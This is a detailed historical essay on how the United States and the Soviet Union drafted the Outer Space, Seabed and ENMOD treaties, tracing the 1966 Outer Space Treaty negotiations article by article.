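# How the United States and the Soviet Union drafted the Outer Space, Seabed and Environmental Modification treaties

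## What the three treaties are and how a UN treaty text is made

The Outer Space Treaty (1967), the Seabed Arms Control Treaty (1971) and the Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD, 1977) are Cold War agreements that restrict what armed forces may do in space, on the ocean floor and with the natural environment. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on most of the text of each between 1966 and 1976. Other governments then changed the wording in committee, the United Nations General Assembly approved the result, and any state could join. All three are still in force.

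Spaceflight prompted the Outer Space Treaty, the first of the three. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, and a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can in principle put a bomb there. Under Article IV of the treaty (United Nations, 2002), parties promise not to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit around the Earth, install them on celestial bodies or station them in space in any other way. The rules are stricter for the Moon and other celestial bodies, which states may use only for peaceful purposes. States may not build military bases or fortifications there, hold manoeuvres or test weapons of any type, although military personnel may take part in scientific work. Article IV does not ban conventional weapons in orbit.

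The second treaty covers the seabed. By the 1960s, better oceanographic technology had made the ocean floor look both rich and usable, and governments feared that rivals would build military installations there, including ones that could launch nuclear weapons, according to *Seabed Arms Control Treaty*, one of a series of treaty histories from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Article I, as reproduced in *Seabed Treaty Text* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit group, forbids parties to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction on or under the seabed, along with any structure specifically designed to store, test or launch them. The ban does not bind a coastal state within its own seabed zone, a band 12 miles wide off its coast.

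ENMOD deals with techniques that were still mostly speculative. FAS notes that they had no major role in military planning but could have become a serious danger if states had developed them. The convention covers any deliberate manipulation of natural processes that changes the Earth, its atmosphere or outer space. *The ENMOD Convention* (2026), a factsheet from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives hurricanes, tidal waves and altered weather patterns as examples of what such manipulation might produce. Under Article I, parties promise not to use these techniques for military or other hostile purposes. The promise applies only if the effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe" and the victim is another party to the convention.

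### Non-armament treaties and their two models

Most arms control tries to limit or remove weapons that are already deployed. A non-armament treaty keeps weapons out of a place, or rules out a use, before anyone has deployed any. According to FAS's *Antarctic Treaty*, the premise is that excluding weapons is easier than eliminating or controlling them once they have arrived. Nobody has to dismantle anything, and no military service has yet built its plans around the weapons.

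FAS applies the word to the treaties on Antarctica, Latin America, outer space and the seabed. ENMOD is not on that list and fits the idea less well, because it bans a kind of act rather than covering a region. It also leaves the techniques lawful and gives parties a right to exchange scientific information about their peaceful use. It belongs with the other two in the broader sense that its drafters were trying to stop a form of warfare before it was fully developed.

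The drafters had two earlier treaties to work from. Twelve states signed the first, the Antarctic Treaty, on 1 December 1959. It reserves the continent for peaceful purposes and bans military bases, manoeuvres, weapons tests and nuclear explosions there. It contributed the idea of closing an entire region to weapons in advance, and some of the wording for doing so. Musto (2019), in *Antarctic Arms Control at 60*, points out that the Outer Space Treaty's list of forbidden military activities is nearly identical to the Antarctic one.

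The space and seabed treaties borrowed only partly from the Antarctic Treaty. In Antarctica, observers from the consultative parties may go anywhere at any time and may inspect from the air. On the Moon, a party may visit another's station only with reasonable advance notice and on a reciprocal basis, and the Outer Space Treaty gives no comparable right to inspect objects in orbit. On the seabed, parties may observe one another's activities if they do not interfere with them. The seabed ban is also narrower than the Antarctic one, because it applies to weapons of mass destruction but not to other military equipment.

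The other model was the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, whose full title is *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space and under Water*. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union wrote it among themselves and then invited all other states to join. It supplied both this procedure and the closing articles needed to carry it out. Its Article III opens the treaty to all states, lets latecomers join at any time and names the three governments as depositaries, which hold the treaty and receive each state's formal consent. Article XIV of the Outer Space Treaty and Article X of the Seabed Treaty repeat these provisions almost word for word.

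Under the test ban, any of the three original parties can veto an amendment. The drafters left this veto out of the two later treaties, under which an amendment needs a majority of the parties and binds only the states that accept it.

The treaties have three depositaries for a political reason. Each side in the Cold War refused to recognise certain governments that the other side recognised, such as East Germany's. *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a United Nations handbook for treaty drafters, explains that negotiators used joint depositaries when they wanted every state to take part but could not acknowledge some of the governments concerned. A government could deposit its papers in whichever of the three capitals would accept them. Keeping some governments out may also have been a motive. According to Gregor (1963), in *Explanatory Memorandum, Limited Test Ban Treaty*,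 a Czechoslovak foreign ministry paper, Moscow wanted to be a depositary of the test ban partly to exclude governments that it did not recognise.

ENMOD dropped the arrangement and named the UN Secretary-General as sole depositary. One obstacle to doing so had been that successive Secretaries-General maintained they should not decide which disputed territories counted as states. The General Assembly removed that obstacle in December 1973 by settling that the Secretary-General would follow the Assembly's practice on the question, according to the United Nations handbook.

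### From draft to law

A treaty of this kind begins when a government tables a draft, meaning it formally submits a text to a committee for negotiation. The outer space draft went to the Legal Subcommittee of the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, a group of 28 states. The other two went to the Geneva disarmament committee, a standing body that reported to the General Assembly.

Delegations then negotiate the text article by article. They submit amendments as working papers, a working group records the articles it has accepted, and the committee reports to the body above it. The documents that UNOOSA, the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs, lists for the Outer Space Treaty illustrate this routine. They include working papers numbered up to 33, submitted by countries including Australia, Brazil, India, Italy, Japan, the United Arab Republic (as Egypt then called itself) and the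 United Kingdom, as well as the superpowers. Nine further papers set out the articles that the working group had accepted.

A committee can also agree on how to read an article without changing it. The Geneva committee did this for four articles of ENMOD and put the agreed interpretations, called understandings, in its report. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs page *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* treats them as an integral part of the convention even though they are not in its text.

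The Geneva committee's report goes next to the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee for disarmament and security, where every UN member has a seat. In 1970, the report had a revised seabed treaty in its annex, according to UN records of the debate. The treaty had been revised because the Assembly had asked the Geneva committee a year earlier to take account of the proposals UN members had made. When the First Committee is satisfied, it recommends a draft resolution to the full Assembly.

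The resolution, with the treaty attached, commends the text to governments or refers it to them for consideration, and asks the depositary to open it for signature. The Assembly adopted the Outer Space Treaty resolution without a vote. It was slightly divided over the Seabed Treaty and considerably more divided over ENMOD.

A state takes on no treaty obligation by voting for a treaty in the General Assembly. An Assembly resolution of this sort can *adopt* a text, which, in the terms of the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, means fixing its form and content. The Assembly can recommend a treaty to its members but cannot impose one. A treaty comes into force only for the states that have consented to it, and a vote in the Assembly does not count as consent. A government may therefore vote for a treaty and never join it, or vote against it and join later. ENMOD, for example, received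 96 votes in favour, but UNODA lists 78 parties.

A state normally consents to a treaty in two steps. It first signs, which shows that it intends to continue the process. This signature does not bind the state to the treaty's terms, but the state must in good faith avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Ratification is the binding step. The time between the two lets governments obtain approval at home, which in the United States means a two-thirds vote of the Senate. Of the 48 states that signed ENMOD, 16 have not ratified it.

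A treaty enters into force, and so binds the states that have ratified it, once it has the number of ratifications its text requires. The Outer Space Treaty needed five and the Seabed Treaty 22, in both cases including the three depositary governments, so either superpower could have blocked either treaty by not ratifying it. ENMOD needed ratification by any 20 states. It entered into force in October 1978, before the United States, one of its two principal drafters, had ratified it. The Senate consented by 98 votes to none in November 1979, and the convention became binding on the United States in January 1980.

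States that did not sign while a treaty was open for signature can still join by accession, a single act with the same legal effect as ratification. Of ENMOD's 78 parties, 46 joined without having signed, and the other 32 signed and then ratified.

### Three forms of drafting

The United States and the Soviet Union put their texts forward in a different way for each of the three treaties. Popular accounts tend to describe all three as joint work by the superpowers, which is true only in a loose sense.

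| | Outer Space Treaty | Seabed Treaty | ENMOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the superpowers submitted | Rival drafts, June 1966 | Rival drafts, spring 1969, then a joint draft, October 1969 | Identical drafts, August 1975 |
| Where states negotiated the text | Legal Subcommittee on outer space | Geneva disarmament committee | Geneva disarmament committee |
| General Assembly decision | Without a vote, December 1966 | 104 to 2, with 2 abstentions, December 1970 | 96 to 8, with 30 abstentions, December 1976 |
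| Depositary | United States, United Kingdom, Soviet Union | United States, United Kingdom, Soviet Union | UN Secretary-General |
| Ratifications needed | 5, including all three depositaries | 22, including all three depositaries | 20, from any states |

Rival drafts are two different texts, one from each superpower. The outer space negotiations began with rival drafts. FAS's *Outer Space Treaty* records that the American draft dealt only with celestial bodies and the Soviet draft with the whole of space. Negotiators merged the two to produce the treaty.

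A joint draft is a single document sponsored by both governments. Only the seabed negotiation produced one, after each side had submitted its own draft. Strictly speaking, then, "joint drafting" describes only the Seabed Treaty from October 1969 onwards.

In August 1975 the American and Soviet delegations in Geneva each submitted a draft of the ENMOD treaty. The two drafts matched word for word because the governments had already agreed on the wording in private talks. They differed from a joint draft only in form, since each government sponsored its own document. This probably made little difference to the other delegations.

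Other states could influence a text more easily if the superpowers had not settled their differences before the committee saw it. When there are two rival drafts, a third state can see where they disagree and back one version of an article against the other. Once the two have agreed, a third state that wants a change has to persuade two governments that have already made concessions to each other. Agreed texts could still change. The superpowers revised the joint seabed draft three times in response to suggestions from other states, and the ENMOD text also changed in committee. According to the United Nations record of the Assembly's meeting on the seabed treaty in December 1970, Indonesia's delegate thanked the two major nuclear powers for proposing a draft and the members of the Geneva committee for preparing the treaty's text.

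## Outer space, 1963–1966: two rival drafts become one text

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a space treaty within months in 1966 because they had already accepted most of its contents in two General Assembly resolutions in 1963. Until that year, the Soviet government had refused to discuss space separately from the rest of the arms race.

Western governments first proposed controls in 1957, when they suggested that international inspectors verify tests of space objects. FAS notes that the Soviet Union, which was then testing its first intercontinental missile and preparing to launch Sputnik, did not accept. In September 1960 President Eisenhower asked the General Assembly to apply the principles of the Antarctic Treaty to space. Under his plan, states could not claim celestial bodies, wage war on them or put weapons of mass destruction into orbit, and the UN would verify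 every launch.

Soviet disarmament plans from 1960 to 1962 also provided for the peaceful use of space, but only if the United States gave up the foreign bases where it kept short-range and medium-range missiles. Western governments refused, arguing that this would upset the military balance.

The Soviet government dropped the condition after the two sides signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963. On 19 September its foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the General Assembly that Moscow wanted an agreement against orbiting nuclear weapons. The next day, President Kennedy said the United States intended to keep weapons of mass destruction out of orbit, according to a declassified paper from the NRO, the agency that runs American spy satellites. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, had already said that the United States had no programme to put such weapons in orbit.

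### What the 1963 resolutions settled

The Assembly adopted Resolution 1884 by acclamation on 17 October 1963. It calls on all states not to put weapons of mass destruction into orbit around the Earth, on celestial bodies or anywhere else in space. It has no provision for verification, but the United States supported it because American officials judged that their tracking systems could detect launches and objects in orbit. Detecting an object does not reveal its contents, however. During the Senate's review of the treaty in 1967, Cyrus Vance, a senior official, conceded that the Soviet Union could orbit a small number of nuclear weapons without American knowledge, but argued that so few would not be a significant threat.

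The UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 1962, the Declaration of Legal Principles, on 13 December 1963. It expanded a 1961 resolution into nine principles. States may explore and use space freely but may not claim any part of it. They are responsible for what their citizens and companies do there, and they must pay for damage their spacecraft cause and help astronauts in distress.

Both superpowers could regard the Declaration as partly their own work. In *The USSR and the 1967 Treaty on Outer Space*, Kolosov (1997), who taught international law at the Russian foreign ministry's university in Moscow, points out that the Soviet Union submitted the first draft, in June 1962, and that most of its provisions survived. Other elements came from an American paper of 1963, according to the U.S. State Department's published diplomatic records. The Declaration left out three Soviet proposals: a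 ban on using space for war propaganda or incitement to hatred, a rule that only states could operate in space, and a ban on reconnaissance satellites.

*The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty* (Dembling and Arons, 1967) is the best guide to how much of this passed into the treaty. Dembling and Arons, who were lawyers at NASA, traced each article through the negotiating records. By their account, Articles I to III restate the Declaration's first four paragraphs and Articles V to IX restate the other five in a different order, which accounts for eight of the thirteen substantive articles. The first paragraph of Article IV repeats Resolution 1884. The treaty's new material was the military rules for the Moon in the rest of Article IV, and Articles X to XIII.

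Turning these principles into a treaty still mattered because the resolutions did not bind anyone. An article from the time of the treaty, reprinted in The Foreign Service Journal (2017), adds that the Soviet government had proved far more reluctant to violate treaties than UN resolutions.

The conversion also caused legal problems. In July 1966 Austria's delegate warned that language suited to a resolution might not work as a treaty obligation, according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Fifty-Eighth Meeting* (1966). For example, the Declaration calls astronauts "envoys of mankind", and it was unclear whether "envoy" had its usual diplomatic meaning. The Soviet draft also made international organisations responsible for complying with a treaty they could not join. The Soviet delegate, Platon Morozov, replied that the organisations' member states would be responsible too. The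 treaty includes both the phrase "envoys of mankind" and the provision on international organisations.

### The opening moves of 1966

Little happened for two years after the Declaration. The Legal Subcommittee worked on detailed agreements about rescuing astronauts and paying for damage, and made hardly any progress at its 1965 session. Meeker and Gaither (1965) blamed Soviet unwillingness to reach new agreements with the United States during the Vietnam War in their *Report of the United States Delegation to the Legal Sub-Committee*.

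The war was still going on in 1966, so something else must have made a treaty more attractive, most likely the approach of the first Moon landings. Early that year the Soviet probe Luna 9 became the first spacecraft to land softly on the Moon. *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of American space diplomacy that draws on US archives, says American officials then worried that astronauts might arrive before there was a binding rule against territorial claims. Delegates at the talks that summer also wanted rules in place before anyone landed.

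President Johnson proposed a treaty on 7 May 1966, in a statement to reporters at his Texas ranch. It made five points:

- All countries should be free to explore and use the Moon and other celestial bodies, and none should claim sovereignty there.
- Scientists should be free to investigate, and countries should cooperate in their research.
- Countries should study how to avoid harmful contamination.
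- Astronauts of one country should help those of another when necessary.
- No country should station weapons of mass destruction on a celestial body, test weapons there or hold military manoeuvres.

Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the UN, followed up on 9 May by asking Kurt Waldheim of Austria, who chaired the Outer Space Committee, to convene the Legal Subcommittee early. Two days later he gave the Soviet ambassador a written outline of twelve points. It added reports on missions and open access to all areas of celestial bodies. Goldberg quotes the outline in the letter at the front of the United Nations' *Draft Treaty Governing the Exploration of the Moon and Other Celestial Bodies* (1966).

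Gromyko answered on 30 May with a letter asking the General Assembly to take up the subject in the autumn. It contained four principles but no draft treaty. The principles were close to Johnson's: free exploration, no territorial claims, cooperation between states, and use for peaceful purposes only. Gromyko went further than Johnson on military matters by proposing a ban on "military bases or installations of any kind", and the word "installations" later caused an argument.

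Until then, both governments had discussed only the Moon and other celestial bodies. Their drafts, both dated 16 June, differed in scope because the Soviet one covered all of space. Kolosov's explanation is that the wider draft was closer to the Assembly's recommendation of a treaty based on the 1963 principles, which applied everywhere in space. This is plausible, but it remains a guess about Soviet thinking because Kolosov cites UN documents and newspapers, not internal Soviet papers.

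Kolosov also claims that the Soviet draft came a day before the American one. His claim seems to rest on the dates of the UN documents, 16 June for the Soviet draft and 17 June for the American, but Goldberg's letter submitting the American draft is dated 16 June.

The governments also sent their drafts to different places. Goldberg sent the American text to the Outer Space Committee and proposed that its Legal Subcommittee start work on 12 July. The Soviet mission sent its text to the Secretary-General for the Assembly's autumn agenda, because Moscow had wanted to wait until then. On 17 June Soviet diplomats reversed their position and suggested starting even earlier than 12 July. Within a week the two sides had agreed to meet on the American date in Geneva, the Soviet choice. These small concessions gave them about two months to negotiate before the Assembly met.

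### The trade over scope

When the Subcommittee met, Morozov proposed using the Soviet draft as the basis for discussion, and Czechoslovakia agreed. Goldberg wanted to examine both drafts together. India's delegate, Krishna Rao, supported this and complained that the members had met at very short notice. He added that agreement between the superpowers did not oblige other countries to accept their approach, and that a third text might still emerge. The chairman, Manfred Lachs of Poland, postponed the question until the end of the general debate.

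The difference in scope mattered most for nuclear weapons. The Soviet draft repeated Resolution 1884's full ban on weapons of mass destruction in space. Article 8 of the American draft invoked the resolution but barred such weapons only "on or near a celestial body", which left out Earth orbit, where they would have been of most military interest. *The Province of All Mankind* describes both drafts as banning nuclear weapons in space, which makes them sound more alike than they were.

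Support for the wider scope extended well beyond the Soviet bloc, to non-aligned states and some of America's allies. Japan wanted the treaty to cover all of space as far as possible. Lebanon backed the Soviet Union's proposed ban on weapons there, and Mexico argued that the treaty should apply above all to the space around the Earth. The United Arab Republic also wanted both space and celestial bodies included, according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Sixty-Second Meeting* (1966). Dembling and Arons add France, India and Austria to the list of supporters.

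Besides their political argument, these delegations made the practical point that several of the proposed articles would be very hard to apply to celestial bodies alone. Morozov said, for example, that it made little sense to ban nuclear weapons on the Moon and ignore those in orbit. Canada's delegate, who did not take a side, remarked that the Soviet draft covered "more space, so to speak", while the American draft "covered more ground", with provisions on exchanging information, scientific cooperation, access and contamination.

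The two sides exchanged concessions around the close of the general debate, on 19 July. Morozov said that the Soviet delegation was prepared to consider including "certain points from the United States draft". Goldberg replied that the United States would take account of Soviet and other views on scope. At the next meeting the American delegation recognised a consensus that the treaty should include outer space "along the lines of the U.S.S.R. draft". Morozov's offer came first in the meeting records, although Dembling and Arons, who cite those records, describe it as given in return for the American concession.

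The trade was uneven because the United States accepted the wider scope outright, while the Soviet Union had promised only to consider the American provisions on reporting and access and then disputed them for months.

The United States probably found the concession easy to make. According to *The Province of All Mankind*, extending the treaty to all of space did not interfere with American plans, and the United States had already endorsed the same ban in Resolution 1884. The article in The Foreign Service Journal notes that the orbital ban went beyond the State Department's initial planning. Both can be true, if American officials had not sought a binding ban but saw little reason to refuse one. It is therefore hard to say how much the other delegations influenced the result. They certainly helped the Soviet side, and they allowed the United States to give way to a majority of the Subcommittee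 rather than to Moscow.

### Article IV, clause by clause

The first paragraph of Article IV bans weapons of mass destruction throughout outer space, in almost the same words as Resolution 1884.

The ban on weapons in orbit in Article IV cannot have come from the American draft. Austria's delegate compared the two drafts on 13 July, and in the United Nations record only the Soviet text mentions orbit around the Earth. Dembling and Arons write that Article IV came from Articles 8 and 9 of the American draft, but a little later they say that the United States accepted the first sentence of the Soviet article.

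The ban applies to weapons that a state places in orbit or stations in space. American officials did not read it as covering intercontinental missiles, which pass through space on the way to their targets.

The second paragraph contains the stricter rules for the Moon and other celestial bodies. Both drafts followed the model of the Antarctic Treaty and reserved these bodies for peaceful purposes.

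The United States rewrote its two articles as a single article modeled on the Soviet version, and by the end of July the two sides had agreed on all but two points in this paragraph.

One disagreement was over the word "installations". The American text of 1 August banned "military bases and fortifications", and the Soviet delegation wanted "installations" added between the two. Morozov gave little reason beyond saying that the Russian words for bases and fortifications might not cover every structure an army could build. The American delegation thought the word too vague. Dembling and Arons suggest that it feared the word would ban peaceful facilities that soldiers had built or lived in.

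*Negotiating Issues in Forming the 1967 Treaty on Outer Space* (Dembling, 1997) instead describes the point about peaceful facilities as part of the Soviet case. The 1967 article is the better source because it was written within a year of the talks and cites the meeting records for each side's statements.

The other, more important point was military equipment. The first American draft allowed "military personnel, facilities or equipment" on celestial bodies for peaceful purposes, much as the Antarctic Treaty allows military personnel and equipment in Antarctica. Morozov objected that allowing military equipment would create a loophole in one of the treaty's most fundamental provisions. Bulgaria and Hungary supported him. The American delegation answered that much space equipment, including the rockets that carried astronauts, had come out of military research. Britain's delegate argued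 that equipment should be judged by its purpose, not its origin.

The United States eventually accepted the word "installations", and the Soviet Union accepted the provision on equipment. The final wording partly met the Soviet objection by omitting the word "military" before "equipment" and permitting only what is necessary for peaceful exploration. Dembling and Arons conclude that a state could not put military equipment on the Moon unless it could show that the equipment was solely for peaceful use.

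Accounts differ on when this was settled. *The Province of All Mankind* says the Soviet delegation quickly dropped its reservations about American "barracks" on the Moon. Dembling and Arons date the agreement on both points to after the Subcommittee's September meetings in New York, and FAS also lists military equipment and personnel among the questions the two sides resolved privately that autumn. The later date is more convincing, because the American text of 1 August still lacked the word "installations".

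### Why orbit has looser rules than the Moon

Several delegations asked why the treaty should reserve the Moon for peaceful purposes but not the space around it. On 19 July, the United Arab Republic expressed regret that both drafts demilitarised celestial bodies but not outer space. India, Iran, Brazil and Mexico, among others, later raised the same point.

The main reason was that both superpowers already had military satellites in orbit, but neither had anything military on the Moon, so a ban on lunar bases affected only plans. A ban on military uses of orbit would have required them to give up working systems. It would also have raised controversial questions that belonged to the wider disarmament talks, as Dembling and Arons explain.

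Delegations that wanted a broader rule accepted this one to get a treaty quickly. Japan's delegate said that all space activities should be peaceful, but that Japan could accept a rule for celestial bodies alone because a treaty was needed soon. Morozov said that the exclusively peaceful use of outer space would be one of the questions left for later.

The Soviet draft of 1966 did not contain a ban on military uses of outer space, though Kolosov's statement that it was unfortunately "not possible to agree" on one could give the impression that Moscow sought it that year. The Soviet Union had tried to outlaw reconnaissance satellites in 1962, but it dropped the idea during the work on the Declaration and did not revive it in the treaty draft.

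The American government had its own difficulty with the word "peaceful". Goldberg told the Assembly in September 1965 that space should be used for peaceful purposes only, while the United States was flying military satellites. His statement was consistent with those satellites only if "peaceful" meant non-aggressive rather than non-military. Dembling and Arons offer a version of this reading for orbit, suggesting that any military use of space must be non-aggressive because Article III applies the UN Charter there. The word's meaning matters less on the Moon, where Article IV lists the main activities it forbids.

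### Which draft each article came from

The table follows Dembling and Arons, except in the entries for the first paragraph of Article IV and for Articles XII and XIV to XVII. Those entries come from comparing the American draft with the agreed text, of which the CIA (1967) kept a copy.

| Treaty article | Main source | Earlier basis |
|---|---|---|
| I. Free exploration, for the benefit of all | Soviet preamble and Article I | Declaration, paragraphs 1–2 |
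| II. No national claims | Soviet Article II, nearly the same as US Article 1 | Declaration, paragraph 3 |
| III. International law applies | Soviet Article III | Declaration, paragraph 4 |
| IV, first paragraph. No weapons of mass destruction in space | Soviet Article IV | Resolution 1884 |
| IV, second paragraph. Peaceful use of celestial bodies | Both drafts; military personnel from US Article 9 | Antarctic Treaty |
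| V. Help for astronauts | Soviet Article IX; duty to warn of dangers from a US proposal | Declaration, paragraph 9 |
| VI. State responsibility | Soviet Article VI | Declaration, paragraph 5 |
| VII. Liability for damage | Soviet Article VII | Declaration, paragraph 8 |
| VIII. Control and ownership of objects | Soviet Article V | Declaration, paragraph 7 |
| IX. Contamination and consultation | Soviet Article VIII, with additions from US Article 10 | Declaration, paragraph 6 |
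| X. Observing space flights | Soviet Article I, much weakened | None |
| XI. Reporting | US Article 4, weakened | Resolution of 1961 |
| XII. Visits on celestial bodies | US Article 6, weakened | Antarctic Treaty |
| XIII. International organisations | Neither draft; arose from the debate on Article VI | Declaration, paragraph 5 |
| XIV–XVII. Joining, amendment and withdrawal | Amendment and withdrawal close to US Articles 15 and 16 | Partial Test Ban Treaty |

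The Soviet draft supplied most of the wording. Dembling and Arons had no obvious motive to exaggerate this, since they worked for the American government and Dembling was on the American delegation. Kolosov, on the Soviet side, claims only that the drafters made extensive use of the Declaration's text. The Soviet Union did not necessarily win most of the arguments, though, because its draft largely copied the Declaration, which the United States had helped write and had voted for. American delegates could therefore accept Soviet articles on liability and state responsibility, subjects their own draft did not mention, with only small changes of wording.

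The final treaty omits some American proposals altogether. The United Nations text of the American draft allowed any party to take a dispute to the International Court of Justice, and it would have brought the treaty into force after only two ratifications. It also limited membership to states that belonged to the UN or certain related bodies, or that the General Assembly invited. Mongolia objected to provisions that restricted participation, and the final treaty is open to all states.

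The Subcommittee's working group moved quickly where a text from 1963 existed. It accepted its first article, on the control of space objects, on 27 July, according to the chairman's interim report (United Nations, 1966). By 2 August it had accepted texts for Articles I to IX, all of which had a basis in the 1963 resolutions, though the two disputed points in Article IV remained open. When the Geneva meetings ended on 4 August, the group had not accepted a text for any of Articles X to XIII.

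## Outer space, July–December 1966: the last disputes and what other states changed

The four articles still missing after Geneva covered tracking stations on Earth (Article X), reports on space missions (XI), visits to stations on the Moon (XII) and the position of international organisations (XIII). The dispute over tracking stations nearly stopped the treaty.

### Tracking stations

A spacecraft in orbit soon passes out of range of any single ground station, so a space power needs stations in many countries. By Morozov's count, the United States had agreements with 23 countries that let it track its spacecraft. The Soviet Union wanted a more equal position.

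The Soviet draft of June promised "equal conditions to States engaged in the exploration of outer space". In Geneva Morozov explained that if state A let state B build a tracking station on its territory, state A would have to give state C the same opportunity, although it could refuse both. Lawyers call this a most-favoured-nation clause. Dembling and Arons write that few delegates expected Moscow to risk the rest of the treaty over it. On 29 July, however, the Soviet delegation proposed a separate article on equal conditions, and in September it submitted a new version under which the country using the facilities would pay the host's expenses.

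Goldberg and Morozov debated the proposal in New York on 16 September, the last day of the session. According to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Seventy-Third Meeting* (1966), Goldberg said it would reward countries that refused to cooperate. A country that had hosted nobody could demand help from any country that had hosted someone else, without owing anything in return. He also said that the hosts' obligations would grow with every new space power, which might deter them from joining the treaty.

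Morozov answered that the United States, for political reasons, wanted to keep the Soviet Union out of the countries that hosted American stations. He also complained that the treaty would make his government hand over information it had gathered at great expense, while other parties could refuse it tracking facilities. He was right that the Americans had an advantage to protect, but Goldberg's argument was stronger because removing that advantage would have burdened the host countries.

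Dembling and Arons list twelve states that sided with the United States: Britain, France, Italy, Belgium, Sweden, Austria, Canada, Mexico, Brazil, Australia, Japan and Lebanon. Some had taken milder positions in Geneva, where Austria had only doubted that the idea was feasible and Mexico had said it could not take a position until it knew what the space powers would accept in return. Several had a direct interest. Van Eijk's *The exclusive making of space law* (2025), a study based on diplomatic archives, counts Mexico and Brazil among the countries that hosted American stations. Australia's delegate, Kenneth Bailey, pointed out that a host had to settle a station's cost, size, site and use of foreign staff, and could do so only with the country that wanted to build it.

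Hungary and Bulgaria supported the Soviet proposal. Bulgaria's delegate added that the articles on visits and reports could not be separated from it, and the Soviet side refused to adopt any more articles until the question was settled. Lachs closed the session without a complete text.

The two governments reached a compromise that autumn, after talks that also involved countries hosting American stations. Under Article X, a party need only "consider on a basis of equality" another party's request to observe its space flights, and the two states agree on the terms. Goldberg told the First Committee that a state receiving such a request could take its own interests into account, and nobody contradicted him. Dembling and Arons conclude that the Soviet Union had essentially given in, but they do not explain why it did.

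### Visits and reports

Following the Antarctic model, the American draft would have kept all stations and vehicles on celestial bodies open "at all times" to other states active there. The Soviet delegation accepted open access in principle, provided that host and visitor agreed on the time of each visit and that access was "on a basis of reciprocity".

Goldberg objected that requiring prior agreement implied "a sort of veto", in the words of the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Seventieth Meeting* (1966). Morozov worried that visitors might endanger astronauts or disrupt their work, and some delegations that usually supported the United States thought he had a point. Japan suggested that visitors take precautions against interfering, and Italy suggested that they avoid times when a visit would endanger lives. On 12 September the United States dropped "at all times" and drew on both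 suggestions. Under Article XII, a visitor gives "reasonable advance notice" so that the two sides can consult and take precautions. Goldberg later told the Senate that this did not allow the host to veto a visit.

The word "reciprocity" caused more suspicion because the Soviet delegation never properly defined it. Some delegates feared that a country with no wish to inspect other stations could close its own. Countries without a station on the Moon might have no right to visit one, since they had nothing to offer in return. On the narrowest reading, a country with five stations could bar a rival with one station from four of the five.

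Goldberg offered to accept the word "reciprocity" if everyone agreed that it let a state turn away visitors only from a country that had turned away that state's visitors. Article XII uses the word without defining it this way, so the American reading rests on Goldberg's statements at the time.

The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over whether reports should be compulsory. The American draft required states to report promptly to the UN Secretary-General on their activities on celestial bodies and to publish their findings. The Soviet Union proposed reporting "on a voluntary basis", with no mention of findings. Morozov cited the Assembly's 1961 resolution on space, under which states exchanged information voluntarily. Canada's delegate replied that the resolution did not prevent a treaty from going further. Sweden's delegate wanted a legal duty to report because only two countries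 had much to report.

In September the United States offered to limit the duty to report with a phrase from the Antarctic Treaty. Under Article XI, states inform the Secretary-General, the public and scientists "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable". Each government judges for itself what is feasible, so the duty is weaker than the one in the American draft. It is also wider, covering all of space, as Mexico and Sweden had wanted.

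### What the other 26 members changed

Developing countries won a change to the treaty's opening article. The Soviet draft mentioned in its preamble that space exploration should benefit countries whatever their level of economic or scientific development. A preamble creates no obligations of its own, and delegates from India, Brazil and the United Arab Republic, among others, wanted these words in the binding text. The negotiators added them to Article I and kept similar words in the preamble.

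The United Arab Republic had proposed requiring space powers to provide facilities so that other countries could take part in exploration. The negotiators did not adopt the proposal, which was printed in the United Nations' *Interim Report by the Chairman* (1966). Brazil's delegate welcomed the wording on development but said it was not enough without a duty to share information.

The clause still worried American senators. At hearings in spring 1967, J. William Fulbright and Albert Gore Sr. asked Goldberg whether Article I might force the United States to make its communications satellites, including military ones, available to every country. He replied that the article stated general goals and that countries would need separate agreements to share particular satellites. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee then recorded its understanding that the article's opening paragraph left the United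 States free to decide how to share the benefits of its space activities. This was only one government's interpretation, but the treaty has no procedure for settling disputes, so a country that read the clause differently would have had little chance of enforcing its own interpretation.

European governments cared more about international organisations, because they explored space through joint bodies such as the European Space Research Organisation. The Soviet text gave these bodies duties but no rights, and Sweden's delegate said that Soviet generosity towards them "was rather limited".

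Britain proposed that an organisation could accept the treaty by filing a declaration. Most of the treaty's provisions would then apply to the organisation as they did to a state. Morozov refused to put organisations on an equal footing with states. He also warned that governments could evade the treaty by acting through an organisation that had not yet filed a declaration. Italy's delegate saw the same loophole, and India's delegate asked how states that were a minority of an organisation's members could make it file a declaration.

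Article XIII only partly settles how the treaty applies to international organisations. The treaty covers whatever its parties do in space through such an organisation, and they must settle practical questions either with the organisation or with other members that are parties. However, the organisation itself cannot accept the treaty.

Some smaller proposals also succeeded. The United Arab Republic proposed the last sentence of Article XI, under which the Secretary-General should be ready to pass on reports "immediately and effectively". India and Australia wanted the treaty to allow for separate, more detailed agreements on rescuing astronauts and paying for damage. Lebanon's delegate doubted that a treaty could refer to agreements that did not yet exist, so the Assembly instead requested further work on them in its resolution.

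Japan had less success with its proposal that states notify the Secretary-General before carrying out potentially harmful experiments in space. Morozov said that states could inform one another more quickly without an intermediary and that the Secretary-General should have no role in applying the treaty. Japan then offered to let states notify either the Secretary-General or the countries concerned, but the Soviet delegation rejected that too, according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Seventy-First Meeting* (1966). Article IX requires a state to consult others before such an experiment but gives the Secretary-General no part in the process.

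Japan also withdrew a proposal that states take "maximum care" to preserve the environment and natural resources of celestial bodies. Its delegate suspected that the space powers were afraid of tying their own hands. Other proposals that failed include:

- India's attempt to make states absolutely liable for damage caused by their spacecraft
- Mexico's request for a clear boundary between national airspace and outer space
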